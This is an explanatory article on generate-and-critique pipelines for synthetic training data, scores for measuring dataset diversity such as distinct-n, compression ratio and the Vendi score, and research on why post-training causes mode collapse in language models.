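# Using language models to generate and critique training data for diversity

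## The parts of a generate-and-critique pipeline

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers then use to train the same model or another one. Most methods for producing it have two steps, as Havrilla, Dai and colleagues observe in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024). First, a model called the generator writes many candidate examples. Then a critic, which may be another model or an ordinary program, discards the weak ones. Some critics also correct candidates or request new ones of a particular kind.

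Developers turn to synthetic data mainly because human data is running short. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) write that expert-written examples are expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may do little to improve a model that already performs about as well as its supervisors. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection that training will use up all public human text, with 2028 as the median year. Generated text also lets a developer choose the style, difficulty and topics of the data. But a generator can produce many similar examples, so Yang and colleagues see the quality and diversity of generated data as the new bottleneck.

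### How developers train the models

Every model in such a pipeline starts out as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In pretraining, developers adjust its parameters to make each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text as probable as possible given the tokens before it. A base model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Given three arithmetic problems, it will probably write a fourth, but if asked for an arithmetic problem about trains for ten-year-olds, it may write almost anything.

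Instruction tuning repairs this by training the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training usually comes next. People, or judge models standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to favour the ones that came out ahead. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the goal as making this quantity as large as possible on average:

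r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and r is the reward, a number for how good the response is. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under a fixed reference copy. The second term, weighted by β, penalises drift from that copy. The reward does not measure diversity, because it depends on one prompt and one response and not on how similar that response is to the model's other responses. Song notes that such objectives often concentrate probability on a narrow set of favoured answers, an effect known as mode collapse.

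Reinforcement learning updates a model towards outputs that earn reward. The reward can be computed without subjective judgement. In arithmetic, for example, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and return 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A common reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

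The teacher is the model that produces the training data, and the student is the model that learns from it. Often the student's developers have only the teacher's text and not its internal probabilities. In that case, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, the training is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, so the student cannot learn an ability from the teacher if those outputs never show it.

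### From a prompt to a training set

Suppose a developer wants to improve a small model's grade-school arithmetic. The usual benchmark is GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 human-written word problems, some 7,400 for training and 1,300 for testing. These problems are easy for large models, but small models still have room to improve.

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, built a pipeline for this task in which the generator, a base model, was prompted with just three example problems and continued with new problems and solutions until it had written 1,000. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a problem, in which a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across. The city is eight 9-mile stretches wide, so the fog takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 minutes to cover it.

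The critic then checks that the question makes sense and that the solution answers it. In *BARE*, an instruction-tuned model rewrote each problem separately, keeping its idea and fixing its faults. In one case, the base model had written an ambiguous question and a wrong answer, and the instruction-tuned model clarified the wording and corrected the reasoning. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, used a critic that can reject candidates. It receives a candidate and its requirements, writes an explanation, and returns a yes or no. A candidate that fails is dropped, or revised and checked again. For answers that can be right or wrong, the critic is asked separately whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The critic rejected 9% of the GSM8K-style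 problems.

The pipeline then removes near-duplicates. One common method turns each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b this is a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The developer picks a threshold and deletes one problem from any pair above it. Röpke and colleagues use a filter that needs less compute. It measures how many word sequences a rewritten problem shares with its original and discards rewrites that share too many. What counts as a duplicate depends partly on the purpose of the data, though. One of their rewrites moves the fog bank into a scientific experiment and changes the miles to kilometres, so the wording differs a good deal, but the calculation is still 72 ÷ 9 × 256.

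Finally the student trains on what remains. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with about one billion parameters on each of several generated sets and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems:

| Who wrote the problems | Who refined them | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | nobody | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | nobody | about 22% |
| GPT-4o | nobody | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 29.8% |
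| Llama 3.1 70B, base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The base model's problems were more varied than those of its instruction-tuned version, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.313 against 0.421, and they produced a better student model even before any refinement. GPT-4o was also far more useful for refining problems than for writing them. However, refinement improves correctness, so the increase from 22% to 30% or 36% can't be attributed to diversity alone.

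A developer can then use the student as the next generator and repeat the process. Over many rounds, this can lead to model collapse, in which models gradually produce fewer rare cases and become less accurate.

### Quality, diversity and complexity

Researchers do not agree on what "quality" includes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, list diversity as one dimension of quality, alongside validity, fidelity and utility. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no consensus definition. Havrilla and colleagues treat quality, diversity and complexity as separate, which is more useful for synthetic data because the three are not all properties of the same thing.

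Quality is a property of a single example. For the fog bank problem, it depends on whether 2,048 minutes is correct and whether the question has a single answer. One can measure a dataset's quality by scoring every example and averaging the scores. Complexity is also a property of a single example, and roughly means how difficult it is or how many ideas it combines. In a harder version of the fog problem from *DéjàQ*, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows steadily to half that speed, so the solver must work with an average speed (the answer is 384 minutes). Diversity is a property of a set of examples, so it can't be measured for the fog problem alone.

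The categories overlap. Davidson and colleagues point out that including rare cases could equally count as diversity or complexity.

### One hundred correct problems

A dataset is globally diverse if it covers the intended topics, and locally diverse if the examples within each topic differ from one another.

A developer might want 100 word problems spread evenly over ten topics, but the generator produces 60 about shopping, eight each about cooking, travel, sport, school and gardening, and none about the other four topics. Every question makes sense and every answer is right, so the average quality is perfect. But two problems drawn at random share a topic about 39% of the time, compared with 9% in the intended set.

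That is a global failure, and the 60 shopping problems may or may not be locally diverse. They might involve discounts, unit prices, shared bills and change in several currencies, or they might all have somebody buy a few items and ask for the change from $20. Conversely, a set with ten problems on each of ten topics has excellent coverage, but it gives the student very little variety in arithmetic if every problem multiplies two numbers and subtracts the result from a third.

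How much each side matters depends on the size of the set. Davidson and colleagues consider a case with 200 possible combinations of requirements, such as a topic with a format and an audience. A set of 100 examples can cover at most half of them. With 800 examples, the generator can cover each combination four times, but the risk is then that the four examples come out alike.

A critic that reads one problem at a time cannot detect any of this. It gives the sixtieth shopping problem the same verdict it would have given the first, and a hundred copies of one flawless problem would earn a perfect average. A more capable critic model does not help, because its input still leaves out the other problems. Removing near-duplicates does not guarantee diversity either, since 60 shopping problems can all be different enough to pass the filter. Wu also distinguishes a lack of diversity, meaning an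 absence of meaningful variation, from duplicated content.

The experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. Davidson and colleagues compared datasets their system produced with and without its critic, and the diversity scores almost always overlapped. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o one generated example mixed in with three real ones and asked it to pick out the one of lower quality. Random guessing would miss the generated example 75% of the time. GPT-4o generally missed examples from the instruction-tuned generator more often than those from the base model, although the instruction-tuned generator was usually the less diverse of the two, and some of the miss rates were well above 75%. They attribute this to unusual examples in the real data, which the judge mistakes for generated ones. If they are right, a critic of this kind may not only overlook a lack of diversity but also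 add to it by favouring typical examples.

### Where a pipeline can act on diversity

The pipeline starts with seeds, the existing examples or documents that the generator works from. An experiment in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) isolates their effect by building several synthetic versions of GSM8K, all of similar size, from different numbers of seeds. The versions range from 999 variations on each of about seven problems to nine variations on each of about 740.

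The prompt is the easiest part of the pipeline to change. One template in *TreeSynth* (2025) contains an instruction to write ten distinct GSM8K-style problems, but this can only prevent repetition within a single response. If the developer sends the same prompt again without the earlier output, the model has no record of the first ten problems and may well repeat them. Naming a different topic in each prompt avoids this, provided that a person or a model has written a good list of topics.

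A critic can help with diversity once it has some information about the whole set. Röpke and colleagues sort their problems by setting (professional, economic, recreational and so on), find a category whose current problems are of little use for training, and have the model rewrite a strong problem from another category to fit it. For the 100 problems, a count by topic would be enough to trigger requests for the four missing topics.

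Developers who train the generator by reinforcement learning can also use the reward to increase diversity. A reward for correctness alone doesn't push the generator away from shopping problems, because a correct shopping problem gets the same reward as a correct problem about anything else. Song describes a method that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

In the final step, selection, the developer decides which accepted examples go into the training set. A cap of ten problems per topic would cut the 60 shopping problems to ten and make the set much better balanced. But the set would then have only 50 problems, and still none on the four missing topics, because selection can only choose from what the generator has already written.

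## Measuring how diverse a dataset is

Dozens of scores measure how diverse a dataset is, and different scores may rank the same two datasets in opposite orders. Some count repeated wording, some use distances between embeddings, and others rely on labels or ratings from a person or a model.

Diversity is hard to measure partly because the word covers several properties. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses three that come from outside language research: variety (how many categories a dataset contains), balance (how similar in size the categories are) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The 100 word problems in the previous section lack variety, because topics are missing, and balance, because too many problems are about shopping. If all ten topics had been kinds of shop, the set would also have had low disparity.

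### Repeated wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The simplest diversity score, distinct-n, is the share of a dataset's n-grams that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams

The ratio of distinct n-grams to total n-grams is 1 for a dataset that never repeats an n-gram. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares wording-based scores, adds up the ratios for n = 1 to 4, so its maximum score is 4. Only exact matches count as repetition, so if one problem has "bought" and the next has "purchased", "purchased" counts as new.

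ROUGE-L and BLEU measure the overlap between two texts. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. BLEU is the geometric mean of n-gram precision, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) defines it, where precision is the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other. Researchers normally use both to compare a model's output with a human reference. To measure diversity, they let the other texts in the dataset serve as references:

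overlap(D) = average of sim(d, d′) over all pairs of different texts d and d′ in D

A high pairwise similarity score means low diversity. When the similarity measure is BLEU, the score is called Self-BLEU. Like distinct-n, these scores miss paraphrases. They are also slow to compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* gives estimated running times of 48 to 800 hours for pairwise scores on about 50,000 instructions.

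The compression ratio is much faster. One joins all the texts together, compresses the result with a standard program such as gzip, and divides:

CR(D) = size of the joined text / size after compression

Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher compression ratio. Unnatural Instructions, a training set written almost entirely by a language model, has a ratio of 4.19, compared with 2.58 for the human-written set Dolly. However, gzip only searches back about 32 kilobytes, so two identical problems at opposite ends of a large file don't raise the ratio.

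A useful variant of the compression ratio replaces every word with its part of speech before compressing. "The baker sold bread" and "A farmer grew corn" then become the same sequence (article, noun, verb, noun), so the ratio measures how much sentence patterns repeat. On one of two sets of news summaries, this variant detected more differences between journalists' and models' writing than any other score in the comparison.

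### Distances between embeddings

The most common embedding-based score is the mean pairwise cosine distance. For n texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it is:

mean distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ over i < j of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

This diversity measure equals 1 minus the average pairwise similarity that Zhu and colleagues reported for their generators, so it is 0 if all the embeddings point the same way.

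The score is an average, so it doesn't show how the texts are arranged. A dataset with two tight clusters far apart can have the same mean distance as one with texts spread evenly over the space between.

The absolute values are also hard to interpret, because texts that answer the same prompt have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort responses from 43 models by their core idea. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median cosine similarity of 0.70, compared with about 0.11 for pairs that answered different prompts. An average similarity of 0.7 can therefore mean that a generator keeps repeating itself, or only that all the texts answer the same prompt.

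### The Vendi score by hand

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, took a different approach, based on how ecologists count species. Their score is an effective number of distinct items. It starts from a matrix K that lists the similarity of every pair of items, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. One divides K by the number of items, n, and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. (An eigenvalue is a number λ for which multiplying the matrix by some nonzero vector gives the same vector scaled by λ.) The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like the shares of species in a forest and take the exponential of their entropy:

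Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here 0 log 0 counts as 0.

Suppose a dataset has four different word problems, and the similarity is 1 for identical problems and 0 for different ones. Then K/4 has 1/4 along its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so all four eigenvalues are 1/4. The entropy is log 4, so the score is 4.

Suppose the set is A, A, B, B, two pairs of identical items. Multiplying K/4 by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so 1/2 is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of 1/2, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. The entropy is log 2 and the score is 2.

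For three identical problems and one different one (A, A, A, B), the same method gives eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4. The entropy is −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25), or about 0.56, so the score is exp(0.56), or about 1.75. Like the previous set, this one contains two distinct problems, but it has a lower score because it is less balanced.

The average pairwise diversity of these sets is the chance that two random draws differ, if the same item can come up twice:

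| Set | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score | Average pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| A, A, B, B | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| A, A, A, B | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.375 |

(If one leaves out pairs of an item with itself, as in the cosine formula above, the last two averages are 0.67 and 0.50.)

Both scores give the same order here. But 1.75 has a plain meaning, slightly less variety than two equally common problems, and 0.375 doesn't. The average also flattens out as variety grows. With m equally common and completely different items it is 1 − 1/m, so going from 10 kinds of problem to 100 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.99, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 100. (One can turn the average into an effective number as well. For the last set, 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6, a count that gives rare items less weight.)

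With real embeddings, the Vendi score is a less literal count of distinct texts, because similarities are rarely 0. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.7. If every pair of texts has that similarity, four texts have a Vendi score of about 2.2, and ten have a score of about 3.2. The score also depends heavily on the embedding model. For about 800 human essays, *emb-diversity* (2026) reports a Vendi score of 89.0 with an embedding of meaning and 3.3 with an embedding of writing style. Because the maximum score is the number of texts, comparisons also need datasets of similar size.

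### Labels and judges

If the developer knows which properties should vary, labels are easier to interpret. For the score that Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, call attribute diversity, a person or a model assigns each example a combination of values, such as "museum" and "Austin" for a request about sightseeing. The score is the entropy of the combinations:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of examples with combination i. With C possible combinations the maximum is log C, which the dataset reaches when all of them are equally common.

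For the 100 word problems, the shares are 0.60 for shopping and 0.08 for each of five other topics, so H = 1.32. The maximum for ten topics is log 10 = 2.30. The effective number of topics is exp(H) = 3.7, whereas the developer wanted ten. The Vendi score would also be 3.7 if the similarity were 1 between problems on the same topic and 0 between problems on different topics.

The weakness of labels is that variation outside the chosen attributes has no effect, so topic labels measure global diversity but not local diversity.

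An effective number can also hide the shape of a distribution, so it helps to look at the shares too. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphor for time in each of 617 responses and found that 85% used a river. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which is close to what two equally common metaphors would give.

A language model can also rate the diversity of a whole set from 1 to 5. Because the rating doesn't follow a formula, it can in principle reflect plot, reasoning or anything else in the text, but judge models agree poorly. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 95 sets of ten responses, and all five gave the same score to only 5% of the sets. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.39 for diversity, compared with 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty. One judge, Gemini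 3 Flash, rated diversity 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than each of the others.

A more modest use of the judge is to ask it for labels. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) has a model identify the genre, style and tone of each story, and then computes from the counts how evenly the stories are spread across those labels. The model only has to judge one story at a time, and a person can check any label that looks wrong.

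### Four hard cases

The problem "Ana has 12 coins and loses 3. How many coins does she have now?" could be reworded as "After three of her dozen coins vanish, what is left for Ana?" Both ask for 12 − 3, but they share no pair of consecutive words, so distinct-2 is 1, the highest possible value. Any score based on exact wording would count ten such rewordings as ten new problems. Embeddings are better at detecting these repeats, though they may miss one whose setting has also changed, like the scientific version of the fog bank problem.

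A different problem can use nearly the same wording as the original: "Ana has 12 coins and triples them. How many coins does she have now?" Each problem contains 13 pairs of consecutive words, and they share ten of them. Distinct-2 falls to 16/26, or 0.62, even though one problem needs subtraction and the other multiplication. For a developer who wants varied arithmetic, the score ranks the two cases in the wrong order. An embedding would probably also place both problems close together, since both are about Ana's coins. Labels for the operation get both cases right, provided somebody thought to add them.

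An embedding of meaning can miss a template that stays the same while the subject changes. For a developer who wants to detect such templates, compression of parts of speech or a style embedding works better. In *emb-diversity*, human-written and model-written essays on the same topics had almost the same mean distance in meaning (0.825 and 0.824), but their mean distances in style were 0.348 and 0.089.

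**Random text.** A list of random words scores very well on diversity measures because it repeats few n-grams, compresses badly and has little overlap with the next list. For this reason, Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a measure of quality. Low-quality text can also raise the diversity scores of ordinary model output. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a set of system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their own method gave a mean embedding distance of 0.251, against 0.217 for the alternative. When they counted the distance as zero for any pair with a response rated below 3 out of 5 for quality, the values fell to 0.112 and 0.116. On this measure, at least, the extra diversity came from responses that few users would want.

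Longer texts tend to score as less diverse because common words and phrases recur as a text grows, no matter who wrote it. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a sample of 500 news articles had a combined distinct n-gram score of 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. The journalists and subjects were the same, but the full articles averaged 452 words and the openings 76. Length can also change which dataset scores as more diverse. The instruction dataset Dolly had a lower compression ratio than Open Assistant (2.58 against 2.89), which indicates more diversity, but the order reversed when length was controlled (2.83 against 2.37).

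Adding more texts also makes a dataset look more repetitive under distinct-n. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 50 model responses per prompt with only about three human ones, so it avoids distinct-n, which would make the model responses look more repetitive just because there are more of them. It instead averages the overlap between pairs of texts. Scores that sum over texts or pairs have the opposite bias, because they grow with the dataset.

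### Agreement between measures and with people

The choice of score matters more if these scores measure different things. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based scores on datasets whose order of diversity they knew. Each test used five sets of 10,000 items that differed only in variety, balance or disparity. The items were artificial points in one version and Wikipedia sentences in the other. They graded each score by rank correlation, which is 1 if the score puts the five sets in the right order.

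Six of the scores had correlations of at least 0.9 for every component on the artificial points. None did on Wikipedia text, where graph entropy was best, with an average of 0.88. Graph entropy computes how evenly each item's distances to all the others are distributed and adds up the results. The Vendi score averaged 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did only about half as well on Wikipedia as on the artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. But its performance varied a good deal with the embedding model, so this advice may not apply to every setup. No score responded to only one component, so a developer can't tell from a change in one score alone whether variety, balance or disparity has changed.

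Different kinds of diversity score agree moderately with one another. Chen and colleagues computed an n-gram score, an embedding score and a judge's rating for 5,809 sets of ten responses. The sets came from 60 conditions, which combined three models, four tasks and five ways of prompting or sampling.

| Pair of diversity scores | Correlation across the 60 conditions | Correlation across single sets |
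|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Judge and n-gram | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Embedding and n-gram | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The scores disagree because they measure different things, not because they are noisy. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts randomly in half, each score ranked the 60 conditions almost identically in both halves (correlations of about 0.97). As an example of the disagreement, the n-gram score was already near its ceiling for sets that the judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5.

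Diversity scores can agree with each other and still be wrong, and human ratings are an imperfect check because people tend to confuse diversity with quality. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by asking people about pairs of responses and separating meaning from form. Eight people rated 90 pairs, with three ratings for each pair. The cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole responses correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. Even BLEU reached 0.54, although with 90 pairs such differences are uncertain. For form, the embedding's correlation was 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero. The best predictor of the form ratings was whether both responses used lists (0.59).

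This matters because many claims that models all write alike rest on embeddings. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using a scale on which 1 means that responses from two different models are as similar as two responses from the same model, and 0 means that they are as far apart as random pairs. Similarity was 0.91 when measured by embeddings, 0.34 by BLEU, and 0.10 by how the responses ended. The responses were largely alike in meaning but differed in wording and presentation. Measures can also move in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while the sentence-level distance rose by almost 10%.

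Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar reversal between two embedding scores when they collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models. "Time" was the least diverse topic by the mean similarity of each model's responses, but one of the two most diverse by effective rank, which applies the Vendi formula to the way responses vary around their average. Most of the responses were close to the river metaphor, and the small remaining differences were spread across many directions.

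How well a diversity score matches human ratings can also depend on the kind of text. *PLDiv* (2026) compares four embedding-based scores, including one it introduces, with human ratings of sets of ten outputs. The new score followed the ratings well for prompt completion and dialogue, but not for story completion.

### Which measure for which question

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* assumes that no single score measures diversity directly, and specifies a set of scores in advance. Choosing scores in advance is sensible for developers too, since anyone who tries enough scores after the fact will probably find one that improved.

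| Question | Suitable measure | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Do the examples repeat the same wording? | Compression ratio, with Self-BLEU on a sample | Compare texts of equal length and sets of equal size |
| Do they share a sentence template? | Compression ratio on parts of speech, or distances in a style embedding | A shared template may be harmless if the tasks differ |
| How many different meanings are there, in effect? | Vendi score | Use one embedding model throughout and remove incoherent text first |
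| Which of two equally large sets has the more diverse meanings overall? | Graph entropy | The value grows with the size of the set |
| Is a topic missing or too common? | Counts and entropy of labels | Variation within a topic has no effect |
| Would a reader find the examples different? | Human ratings of small sets, or one judge model checked against them | Judge models disagree about absolute scores |

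## Why one model's outputs resemble each other

A language model given the same request many times tends to give much the same answer, even when the request leaves almost everything open. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent four models from different developers five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% mentioned a lighthouse, 48% a keeper and 26.5% someone named Elias. At least one of just eleven words (three names, seven professions and "lighthouse") appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The four models were small, but Hamilton and Mimno observed the same patterns in larger models from the same families.

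Mode collapse also extends across models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

The lower end of that range is weak evidence, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.70 between responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The overlaps in wording are stronger evidence. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. A developer who adds a second generator may therefore get less new material than expected.

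### From training text to a base model

Lighthouse keepers are not common enough in the training text to explain how often they appear in the generated stories. The name "Elias" makes up 2,428 of every million words in those stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 recent novels and about 4 in the fiction that Hamilton and Mimno identified in the pretraining data of OLMo 3, one of the four models.

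A base model that matched its training text perfectly would be exactly as varied as that text. Real models make errors, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, work out what the errors do to diversity. They use the collision probability C, the chance that two independent samples are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. (The average pairwise diversity of the previous section is 1 − C.) If the text has probabilities p and the trained model has probabilities q, then on average over many training runs:

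C(q) = C(p) + variance + squared bias + 2 p · b

Here b is the model's average error on each option, and p · b is the sum of these errors, each weighted by the option's true probability. The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. Suppose a sentence has two equally common continuations, so C(p) is 0.5. One training run gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives 40% and 60%. The errors average to zero across the two runs, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52, so it repeats itself slightly more than the text does.

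The last term can work in the other direction, if the model underrates common continuations. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models from scratch on an artificial language whose probabilities they knew. With the least data, the models were more varied than the language, but at most larger sample sizes they were less varied. The gap also has a limit:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is 0 when p and q are the same distribution, so a model that fits its text closely can't be much more repetitive than the text. Imperfect fitting therefore explains some loss of diversity in base models, but it can hardly explain a 900-fold excess of the name Elias.

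### Learning from a narrow set of responses

Instruction tuning trains a model to make the responses in its dataset as probable as possible. If those responses cover only a few kinds of content, a model that fits them well will also produce only a few kinds. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of about 200,000 short stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models tuned on sets with fewer topics wrote about fewer topics.

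This may also explain why instruction tuning reversed the effect of model size in Qwen and Llama models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after tuning they wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that large models fit the narrow tuning data more closely. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) distinguishes two ways tuning can reduce variety. The model may neglect rare patterns in the tuning data, or it may forget variety it learned in pretraining.

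Instruction tuning is most likely to reduce diversity when one or two teacher models wrote all the responses, because the student learns their habits. But it doesn't have to reduce diversity. Skobelev and colleagues tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before tuning, three of the models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as those of real respondents. The fourth started close to the human level, but small amounts of tuning made it more than twice as repetitive as people. After about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level. The effect of tuning therefore depends on how varied the responses are and how many there are.

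### Preference for the familiar

Preference training adds its own bias. According to research by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), summarised by Skobelev and colleagues, human raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Hiring more raters would not help, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of what raters like, including familiarity.

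The lighthouse stories fit this account only loosely. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data that OLMo 3's developers used after pretraining and found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained one of the eleven words. The share of stories containing one of these words was 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data, 8.0% among the preferred responses in preference training, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories had copyrighted characters or adult content, so they speculate that preference training favours the lighthouse stories because they are safe. Nobody has retrained the model without the lighthouse stories, so the evidence for the connection is circumstantial.

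### Why rare good answers stay rare

The first section gave the usual training objective, a reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Averaged over the model's responses, the penalty is β · KL(π‖π_ref), which is why researchers call the method KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The model that maximises this objective has a known form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

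π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward. For two answers A and B, Z cancels out:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the reference model, when prompted for a metaphor about time, outputs "a river" in 80% of samples and "a thief" in the other 20%.

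| Reward for river minus reward for thief | β | Share of rivers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 60% |

If the two metaphors are equally good, training keeps the original imbalance. If the river is slightly better and the penalty is weak, the thief almost disappears. In the last row, the thief is the better answer but still appears less often. It would have to score β · log 4, or about 0.14, higher than the river to appear equally often.

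GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself leads to collapse under common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers. This contradicts a popular explanation, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adopts, that the direction of the KL divergence causes collapse. The training amounts to minimising the "reverse" direction, KL(π‖π\*), which averages over the model's own responses, so a model is penalised little for never giving one of the good answers. The "forward" direction, KL(π\*‖π), averages over the target's responses and penalises that omission heavily.

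The example supports GX-Chen and colleagues, at least when training brings a model all the way to its target. If the target is 99.8% rivers, a method that matches it perfectly in either direction will produce 99.8% rivers. They propose changing the target by rescaling the rewards so that every high-reward answer gets a substantial probability.

A KL penalty prevents collapse only in a narrow sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents a theorem that the penalty prevents collapse because π\* gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. But some of those probabilities can be so small that a developer who sampled 100 metaphors from the third row of the table would probably not see a thief in any of them.

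Other theoretical work attributes the similarity to the reward term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to concentrate a model on a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only resists this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that real models usually can't represent the ideal target exactly. With a small β, training may then settle on a few valid answers because that is the closest the model can get to the target.

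### Where two versions of Olmo 3 lost their diversity

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the losses stage by stage. They used Olmo 3 because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. One version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other, Instruct, answers directly. For each version, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and computed the mean embedding distance between the final answers. As a percentage of the base model's diversity, the results were:

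| After this stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (instruction) tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened in supervised tuning, on about 2.3 million examples from just two teacher models. Instruct started from the tuned Think model, at 38%, rather than from the base model. It regained diversity when its developers tuned it on responses from a wider range of sources, but preference training then removed most of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues believe preference training had little effect on Think because there was little diversity left to remove.

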